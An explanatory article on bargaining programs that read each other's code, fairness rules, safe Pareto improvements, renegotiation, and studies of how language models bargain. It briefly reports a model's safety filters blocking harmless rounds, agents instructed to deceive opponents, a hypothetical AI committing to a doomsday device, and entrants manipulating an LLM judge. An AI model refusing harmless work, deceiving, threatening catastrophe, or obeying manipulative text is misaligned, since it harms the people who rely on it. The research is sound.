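Yudkowsky also advised ending the list well before the disagreement outcome if the deals become too lopsided. If Alice's list stops at three dollars for herself, Bob gets nothing by claiming seven, because the lists would have met at $2.78 for her, which is below her minimum. The penalty for an unfair claim also has to account for Bob's other opportunities. In Yudkowsky's example, a seller accepts an unfairly low price for paperclips but sells the buyer only half as many. This doesn't penalize the buyer if another seller makes the same offer, since the buyer can take both offers and get the full number for less than the fair price.

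### Giving each side what the other thinks it deserves

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong proposed a simpler solution, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. Bob thinks Alice deserves four dollars and Alice thinks Bob deserves five, so she gets four, he gets five, and they lose only the disputed dollar.

This is the best result for both if neither may get more than the other thinks fair. It also removes any direct gain from exaggerating, because Bob's claim affects only Alice's pay. If each author is more generous than the other expects, the amounts could add up to more than ten dollars, so each program should demand the smaller of the two amounts the authors consider fair for it.

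A program that uses this rule also has to make sure that its opponent does. Alice's could look like this:

```
def other_view(other):
    if not demands_at_most(other, 5):
        return 5
    return min(5, 10 - fair_share(other))
```

The function `fair_share` reads the share that the other program declares fair for itself, and `demands_at_most` searches for a proof that the other program will demand no more than a given amount. Without this check, an opponent could declare nine dollars to be its fair share and demand nine, and Alice's program would ask for one. Bob's program uses six dollars as his fair share and checks that Alice's demands at most four. By Löb's theorem, both programs can find the proofs they need given enough search time, so Alice's demands four dollars and Bob's demands five.

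The main objection to Armstrong's solution is that it lets Bob harm Alice at no cost to himself. If he declared all ten dollars to be his fair share, he would still get five, but she would get nothing. One commenter described "pirates", agents that first maximise their own payoff and then, among equally good options, choose the one worst for the other side. A pirate would always claim all ten dollars. Under Yudkowsky's rule, even a tiny cut stops a pirate from exaggerating, because doing so lowers its own payoff. A slightly larger cut also deters agents that would give up a little money to hurt someone.

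Bob could also threaten to harm Alice by raising his claim unless she lowers hers. Armstrong accepted this but replied that every system has the same weakness. Even with a coin toss, a player can promise to be a kinder winner if the other promises the same.

Other commenters worked out that Armstrong's proposal is the special case of Yudkowsky's in which the cut is zero. When two programs that use Yudkowsky's rule disagree honestly, any cut only lowers both payoffs, so both programmers want it as small as possible. One commenter called the punishment "training wheels" that agents need less as they come to trust each other's decision procedures.

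The cut discourages exaggeration. If each program cuts the other's pay by r dollars for every dollar it gives up itself, Alice gets 4 − r/(1 − r) dollars and Bob gets 5 − r/(1 − r). Exaggeration is still profitable if the fraction of soft opponents is above r.

| Cut per dollar given up | Alice gets | Bob gets | Unclaimed | Soft opponents above which exaggeration pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
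| 1 cent | 3.99 | 4.99 | 1.02 | 1% |
| 10 cents | 3.89 | 4.89 | 1.22 | 10% |
| 25 cents | 3.67 | 4.67 | 1.67 | 25% |
| 50 cents | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 50% |

With no cut, even one soft opponent in the population makes exaggeration worthwhile. A cut of ten cents costs each side only 11 cents in this dispute, so it is a sensible choice unless the author expects many soft opponents.

Another commenter suggested giving the disputed dollar to a third player, Charlie, so that it isn't wasted. Alice and Bob still can't gain by exaggerating, but Charlie profits from their disagreement and could secretly pay Bob to claim more. To counter this, the commenter proposed paying players slightly less when they disagree, or involving enough people that bribing them becomes impractical.

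*Cooperative Oracles* later formalised Yudkowsky's idea for any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes that, by its own standard, don't exploit it.

### Keeping the demands but softening the clash

Yudkowsky's and Armstrong's methods both make the programs ask for less. Another approach keeps the demands the same and changes only what happens when they conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) calls this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, and it is safe if this is true however the original negotiation would have gone.

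In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so both representatives will send armies, and if both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

The countries can instead tell their representatives not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, nobody fights. Each country gives this instruction only if the other does too, since otherwise the other's army could take the desert unopposed.

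The countries don't have to estimate how likely war was or agree on who deserves the desert. The argument assumes only two things about the representatives: they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises the other side can check only afterwards.

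### How a renegotiation program works

Alice and Bob can apply the same idea by adding a step to their programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the result a renegotiation program. It contains an ordinary bargaining program, its default, and a proposal for what to do if the defaults produce an inefficient result. When Alice's program reads Bob's, it does the following:

1. It checks whether Bob's program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its default.
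2. It works out what the two defaults would demand from each other.
3. If the result is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, it plays its part in that improvement.
4. Otherwise, it makes its default demand.

The default demands here are five and six dollars, which add up to more than ten. If both programs propose four dollars for Alice and five for Bob, they get those amounts instead of nothing.

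DiGiovanni and colleagues show that Alice loses nothing by adding this step if she is certain that, whenever the two programs don't renegotiate, Bob's will treat hers exactly as it would have treated her default. This assumption is plausible because her program behaves just like its default in that case, so Bob has no obvious reason to punish her for the extra step.

But the programs still have to propose the same improvement. If Alice proposes five dollars each, and Bob proposes four for her and six for him, they have the same disagreement they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already identified this problem for safe Pareto improvements in general.

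DiGiovanni and colleagues make a match more likely by letting each program propose a set of improvements. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Yudkowsky's lists can serve as these sets if each list also includes every deal that is worse for both sides than a deal already on the list. Alice's and Bob's sets then overlap, and the best point for both is again $3.89 and $4.89.

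The programs need a shared rule for choosing from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the people writing the programs won't fight over this rule, because anyone who dislikes it can get the same result by changing which outcomes their program proposes. They still have to agree on one rule, much as they have to agree on a programming language.

Each set can also depend on how the other program chooses its own. If Alice adds a poor outcome to her set as a last resort, it helps her against an opponent that would otherwise agree to nothing. But it could hurt her against a more generous opponent, because the shared rule might pick the poor outcome over a better one. A conditional set can include the poor outcome only against the first kind of opponent.

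### What the guarantee is worth

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, with these conditional sets, each side can secure at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, even if the programmers predict each other incorrectly. Matthew Rabin established a similar guarantee in the 1990s for players who negotiate before a game and know each other's strategies.

The guarantee works because Alice can safely offer, as a last resort, outcomes that give her at least her worst efficient payoff and give Bob no more than the higher of his own worst efficient payoff and what he would have got anyway. Bob gains nothing from a clash that he couldn't have had by giving in completely, so the offer shouldn't encourage him to cause one. If he makes a similar offer, the two sets of outcomes overlap.

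In the ordinary ten-dollar game, this guarantee doesn't stop one side from taking everything. Giving Bob all ten dollars is an efficient split, so Alice's worst efficient payoff is zero, the same as she gets from a clash. If Bob's program demands all ten dollars and Alice's program yields, the result is already efficient, so renegotiation never starts.

The guarantee matters when failure is costly. Suppose Alice and Bob each lose three dollars if their demands clash. The worst efficient outcome for each is still zero, so the guarantee saves each of them three dollars. Alice's last resort includes every outcome where Bob gets zero and she gets zero to ten dollars, and Bob's includes the reverse. The only outcome in both sets is zero for each, which the programs can reach by both demanding nothing. This avoids the penalty but leaves all ten dollars unclaimed.

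*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger version of this game, in which two countries divide a territory worth 100 and each loses 50 if they go to war. With the guarantee, they avoid war, but either country could still get none of the territory. The guarantee would be worth more in the Scheduling Game, where each person's worst efficient payoff is 1 and the assistants could fall back on the third slot.

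DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiating several times, with both sides gaining a little in each round, may not help a program's author do better. Suppose Alice expects Bob to offer her more each round until she has nearly all ten dollars, as long as she keeps making small concessions. Her best plan is then to concede as little as possible each time. If Bob expects the same of her, both finish with only slightly more than zero.

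The guarantee also depends on how authors break ties. Alice could offer just one last resort, the split that gives her all ten dollars, and Bob could do the same for himself. Their sets wouldn't overlap, so both would still lose three dollars. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that adding the other outcomes doesn't lower Alice's expected payoff, and they assume that an indifferent author will choose the larger set.

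### What remains open

The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on safe Pareto improvements in February 2026, and its *Summer Update 2026* reports that outside participants stressed the need for clearer concepts. In April it published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which lists several problems with the existing results.

Renegotiation can make people take more risks, because they lose less in a clash. Suppose a clash costs each side three dollars, and Bob can either ask for five, which is certain to succeed, or ask for nine, which succeeds with probability q. Without renegotiation, asking for nine averages 9q − 3(1 − q) dollars, which is better than five only if q is above two thirds. If renegotiation raises his payoff from a clash to zero, asking for nine averages 9q, which is better once q is above five ninths. At a probability of 60%, Bob therefore asks for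 nine only because of renegotiation. If Alice's program demands five, the two demands clash and she gets nothing instead of five dollars.

Alice has good reason not to renegotiate with a program that demands more because she is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni describes two ways to define what it means for Bob's program not to do this. Under "participation independence", it makes the same demand as it would if Alice's program didn't renegotiate. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demand as it would if Bob had known before writing it that Alice's program wouldn't renegotiate. Bob's program would meet the first condition but not the second if it demanded six dollars either way, but he would have made it demand five had he known that hers wouldn't renegotiate.

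When authors choose their programs independently, renegotiation programs automatically meet the first condition, because they keep their default demands. They don't automatically meet the second, and DiGiovanni leaves open whether they need to meet it.

Lukas Finnveden found a more direct problem with the argument for the guarantee. Alice's last resort is available to any program that renegotiates this way, however aggressively. If it weren't available, Bob might accept four dollars for her and five for him. Because it means a refusal will leave him with zero instead of minus three, he can insist on nine or more.

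In a comment on *Update for readers*, a revised version of the explanation by Macé and colleagues, one of the authors conceded that this makes the argument "pretty questionable" as it stands. The likely fix is for Alice to offer her last resort only to programs that don't become more demanding because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this should be straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed it formally. The 2024 version called the assumptions about beliefs "mild", while the July 2026 revision calls them "arguably strong".

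Those assumptions could also fail if programs check each other's code only crudely. An author who fears exploitation might have a program check only whether its opponent renegotiates at all, and ignore the other details of the opponent's code. The program might then demand more from any opponent that does renegotiate. Alice would lose by offering to renegotiate with such a program, even if her offer was carefully limited.

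The existing proof also assumes that both sides commit independently. An author who commits first might publish a program to influence the other's choice. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may still hold if one side commits first, but DiGiovanni says this needs more careful checking.

Alice must also be able to verify what Bob's program would have done if hers had been different. Otherwise she can't tell whether it raised its demand because she offered to renegotiate. This may be hard outside the simple setting of short programs, so DiGiovanni asks whether a surrogate goal could replace the check. A surrogate goal is something harmless that an agent comes to care about so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent originally valued. Suppose Alice gives her program a worthless token and makes it treat losing the token as seriously as losing three dollars. If destroying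 the token costs Bob slightly less than carrying out his original threat, he will threaten the token instead. Her program gives in as often as before, but if he carries out the threat, she loses nothing of value. Bob would only need to verify that her program has this goal.

Finally, an early commitment can rule out a safe Pareto improvement before anyone has considered it. DiGiovanni gives an example with two AI systems negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, they will compete for control without the device. If the second system has already bound itself to use the device after any refusal, it can no longer make that agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current AI models endorse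 such commitments.

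## Testing the program against others

Before Alice submits a program, she should run it against opponents whose behaviour she already knows. She can learn a lot by reasoning about the code, but test runs also catch simple mistakes, such as a share rounded up by a cent or a proof search that stops too early.

### A basic set of opponents

The table shows what several of the programs described so far earn on average against six opponents. The reworded copy behaves exactly like the program under test but has different spacing and variable names. The last opponent always demands six dollars because its author thinks that is fair. The part-refusing program sometimes accepts low offers.

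| Program under test | Greedy | Yielding | Equal-split | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Demands six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yielding | 1 | never finishes | 5 | never finishes | never finishes | 4 |
| Equal-split | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Copy-comparing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulating or proving | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Part-refusing | 0.52 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.16 |

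A program that earns five dollars against an exact copy of itself but nothing against a reworded copy is comparing text rather than behaviour. If it never finishes against its own copy, it has no way to stop the two programs from simulating each other endlessly. If it earns nothing against the opponent that demands six dollars, it can't reach a deal with a program written to a different standard of fairness.

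Alice should record the opponent's earnings as well as her own. The yielding program earns more against the greedy program than the equal-split program does, but it lets the greedy program take nine dollars. The part-refusing program lets the greedy program take only $4.72 on average.

Alice needs about a thousand runs to distinguish $4.72 from five dollars with reasonable confidence. The greedy program gets either nine dollars or nothing each time, so its average over 100 runs is typically off by about 45 cents, more than the 28-cent difference between the two figures.

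A few more opponents catch problems that the table misses:

- A program that demands nine dollars from anything that would give way and five from anything that insists. If it earns nine, the program under test gives way too easily.
- A fair program with tangled code. The proving program earns nothing from it.
- A program that always demands three dollars. If the total comes to eight, the program under test is leaving money unclaimed.
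- A program that never finishes. A simulating program without a time limit will hang.

If Alice's program makes concessions to other ideas of fairness, she should also test whether an opponent can earn more by exaggerating its claim. She can raise the opponent's claim from six dollars to seven, then eight, and see how much it earns each time. Under Yudkowsky's rule, its earnings should fall slightly with each step. If they rise instead, other authors will learn to exaggerate.

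No set of opponents is complete. For any program Alice writes, someone could write another that recognises its exact code and treats it worse than it treats any other program.

### Scoring the results

A contest that rewards rank instead of money can spoil the test. Suppose Bob's program demands six dollars. If Alice's accepts four, she gains four dollars but falls two behind Bob. If it refuses, they stay level, so an author who wants to come first may prefer a clash.

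One remedy is to split the programs into two groups, so that each program plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own. Hurting an opponent then doesn't improve a program's rank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* warns that outsiders may not respect this rule. If the organisers publish every program, anyone can run an ordinary tournament and publish a rival ranking. Even if they publish only the scores, readers may treat the highest scorer across both groups as the real winner.

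A single total also doesn't show how much the result depends on the mix of opponents. Alice should keep a separate score for each opponent and weight the scores by how often she expects to meet each one.

### From code to prose

In 2013, LessWrong users held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Programs that tried to analyse that code did badly, and the top finishers ignored it. A tournament the following year gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

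In November 2025, *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2025) announced a contest that uses ordinary prose instead of code. Each entrant submits a few paragraphs, and a language model reads both texts and applies the divider's strategy to the recipient. A commenter who suggested using programs was told that this had proved unworkable, because a program complex enough to analyse others is too complex for others to analyse.

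The same commenter expected the contest to turn into a search for wording that manipulates the model, whatever the other strategy says. To prevent this, the organisers review submissions by hand and reject clear attempts at manipulation. The model is also instructed to follow only the divider's strategy.

The first version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and let the divider choose any split of 60 units. By the ninth tournament, which Glass analysed in August 2026, the judge was Claude Opus 4.6 and the divider had only two options. SHARE gives each side 30 units, and TAKE gives the divider all 60.

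### Nine strategies and their decisions

The test included nine strategies, totaling about five hundred words. Each played every other strategy and a copy of itself, once as divider and once as recipient.

| Strategy | When it shares | Takes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with it if their roles were reversed | Selfish |
| Cooperation coalition | The recipient shares only with cooperative strategies, and would stop sharing with the coalition if the coalition took | Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability, Intelligence, Generous, Selfish |
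| Chivalry | The recipient would share with a player that always shares | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient shares with other conditional cooperators and not with strategies that wouldn't return it | Generous, Selfish |
| Anti-exploiter | The recipient aims for some kind of cooperation, and not only with its own copies | Selfish |
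| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient would share with one another | Selfish |
| Intelligence | The recipient's own decision depends on whom it faces in a way that a simple script couldn't capture | Generous, Selfish |
| Generous | Always | Nobody |
| Selfish | Never | Everyone |

The scoring assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A player who receives x units scores ln(1 + x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Sharing therefore gives each side ln 31, or about 3.43 points, while taking gives the divider ln 61, or about 4.11, and the recipient nothing. If a strategy shares with s of the nine entrants and r of them share with it, its total is

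9 × 4.11 − 0.68s + 3.43r

The divider loses 0.68 points by sharing, while the recipient gains 3.43. Mirror shares with eight entrants and eight share with it, for a total of 59.06. The coalition shares with three and seven share with it, for a total of 59.01.

Generous came second to last because four strategies took everything from it. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Six of the nine strategies are weakly dominated, meaning some other entrant does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The exceptions are the top three: Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry.

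The coalition and Chivalry both share with Mirror and take from Selfish, but they take from each other because they treat Generous differently. The coalition takes from Generous because strategies that share with everyone keep selfish ones alive, while Chivalry punishes any program that takes from Generous. Two programs that would both split money fairly with a third can still fail to split it with each other if each also bases its choice on how its opponent treats others.

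Glass also modelled a population in which strategies that score well become more common. With strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixes ended divided equally among Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator, and Generous died out. The other 20% or so ended in a mix where Generous survived because Chivalry protected it. Always sharing is a poor choice even for authors who want everyone to do well. In Glass's model, when a group of such authors all chose Generous, the total was lower than with any other strategy except Selfish.

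### How much depends on the judge

Two other models judged the same 81 decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 78. At least two of the three models agreed on every decision, and the five disputed ones were all borderline. For example, the models disagreed about whether Intelligence's conditions count as a norm of cooperation. Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked eight harmless rounds involving Chivalry, so Claude Opus 4.8 decided those.

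Despite this agreement, the texts don't settle every case. When Mirror faces its own copy, each shares if the other would, so sharing and taking are both consistent with the rule. The judge chose sharing. In a similar case, where Mirror faced Universalizability, Claude Opus 4.6 compared Mirror to tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. That is a sensible reading of what the author wanted, but it comes from the judge rather than the text. The simulating program avoids the ambiguity because its code specifies what to demand when the chain of simulations ends. An author writing in prose can do the same by stating that the strategy shares whenever both answers are consistent with its rule.

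### How far the ranking depends on the value of money

Without the logarithm, cooperation would earn nothing extra. Suppose each pair divides ten dollars and the authors care only about average winnings. Two strategies that share with each other each get five dollars in each role, for a total of ten. Two that take from each other each get ten dollars as divider and nothing as recipient, which is also ten. A strategy then comes out ahead only by taking from opponents that share with it.

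The table keeps all 81 decisions the same and recalculates each strategy's average in dollars.

| Strategy | Tournament score | As divider | As recipient | Both roles equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 59.06 | 5.56 | 4.44 | 5.00 |
| Cooperation coalition | 59.01 | 8.33 | 3.89 | 6.11 |
| Chivalry | 57.65 | 7.22 | 3.89 | 5.56 |
| Conditional cooperator | 56.30 | 6.11 | 3.89 | 5.00 |
| Anti-exploiter | 55.62 | 5.56 | 3.89 | 4.72 |
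| Universalizability | 55.62 | 5.56 | 3.89 | 4.72 |
| Intelligence | 52.86 | 6.11 | 3.33 | 4.72 |
| Generous | 48.08 | 5.00 | 2.78 | 3.89 |
| Selfish | 40.43 | 10.00 | 0.56 | 5.28 |

Selfish rises from last place to third, and Mirror drops from first to a tie for fourth. The outcome of Glass's population model also depends on this assumption. If half the money is worth exactly half as much as all of it, the population ends up divided equally among Mirror, the coalition, Chivalry and Selfish. If half is worth less than that, as it might be to someone who enjoys gambling, Selfish takes over.

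Mirror's narrow win also depends on the size of the endowment. If the decisions and logarithmic scoring had stayed the same, the coalition would have won with any endowment below about 57 units, and Mirror would have come third with an endowment of ten.

### What happens when the roles are unequal

Every strategy in the tournament divides as often as it receives, so taking from others can reduce what it receives later. A strategy that always divides has no reason to share, so Selfish is best under any scoring that values more money over less. How well a strategy does when it only receives depends on how it would divide, according to its text. Mirror does best in that role because eight of the nine entrants share with it.

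For authors who care about average dollars, Mirror is the best of the nine if they divide in less than a sixth of their games. The coalition is best between one sixth and two thirds, and Selfish is best above two thirds. Under the logarithmic scoring with 60 units, Mirror is best up to just over one half, and the coalition is best from there up to about 91%.

The contest is a good test of whether authors can write conditions that other parties understand. It is a weaker guide to the demand game because a recipient in the contest can't refuse, so demands never clash and a selfish divider always keeps the full amount.

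### Language models that write the programs

The 2013 entrants had to build the analysis of their opponents into their own programs. A language model can instead read the opponent's code and then write a program in response. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested both the reading and the writing, but neither of its games involved splitting money.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner began with 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read a program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time. To check that the models weren't relying on helpful names, they removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. This lowered o4-mini's accuracy only to 84%. Alice can use the same procedure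 to make reworded copies for her own tests.

Weaker models did much better when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 40%, worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, to 80%. Programs that randomise were harder to predict, which matters here because several of the best programs for splitting money draw random numbers.

In the second part, two agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weights model, wrote programs that played against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent could see its opponent's previous program and the earlier results before writing a new program in Python. The new programs could also read each other while they played. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing of three kinds of agent: one that simply maximised its score, one that did so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and one instructed to deceive where that helped.

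The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains a point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. All three kinds of agent generally did best when paired with the cooperative kind. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't substantially outperform their opponents.

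Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also traced how much each program used its opponent's code while running. This was highest in the first stage and then dropped sharply. The agents were still responding to each other, since GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But the agents now analyzed the opponent's code between stages instead of leaving that to their programs. They could not revise this way in a contest where each author submits once.

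The researchers also simulated a population in which successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. Because the results differed even though both games reward cooperation, there is good reason not to assume that either result carries over to splitting ten dollars.

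### How language models divide money without seeing code

If Bob lets a language model choose his demand, Alice may have no code to read. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) gives a baseline for this case. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the demand game and the ultimatum game with 100 tokens. The models saw the rules and the results of earlier rounds, but not their opponent's code or instructions. Most games lasted ten rounds.

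In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the tokens, close to the human average of 40%. In the demand game they asked for 32 to 41%. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more. When the smaller models played one another, their average demands mostly fell between 32% and 51%.

For ten dollars, that range runs from $3.20 to $5.10. Two models at the bottom of it would leave $3.60 unclaimed, and two at the top would demand 20 cents too much between them. An equal-split program would be compatible with any opponent in the range that demands $5 or less. But these figures are averages, and an opponent that averages $4.50 may still demand $6 in some rounds, so Alice should look at individual demands before relying on the averages.

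The results for the largest models are less certain. The 16 mostly smaller models played each other, with five trials planned per pairing, but the nine larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each. The study doesn't show how two of those larger models would split money with each other.

A model's record in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't replace a test on the demand game. Across ten games about cooperation, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%, but Affonso found that more cooperative models didn't systematically demand less in bargaining.

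Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, and only five offered more when the other side could refuse than when it couldn't. A model that offers half even when the other side can't refuse has little reason to offer more when it can, so this doesn't prove that the other five ignore threats. But Alice should check whether a policy of refusing low offers leads to better ones before she relies on it. Four of the models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the other four varied with the amount at stake.

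Araujo and Uhlig varied the stakes and whether the opponent was a person or an AI. They could predict each model's choices fairly well from these two facts. A test should therefore tell the model the real amount and kind of opponent, because results from a thousand-dollar game against a person may not apply to a ten-dollar game against a program.

Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. An author whose program relies on a language model, or is likely to face one, needs to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.
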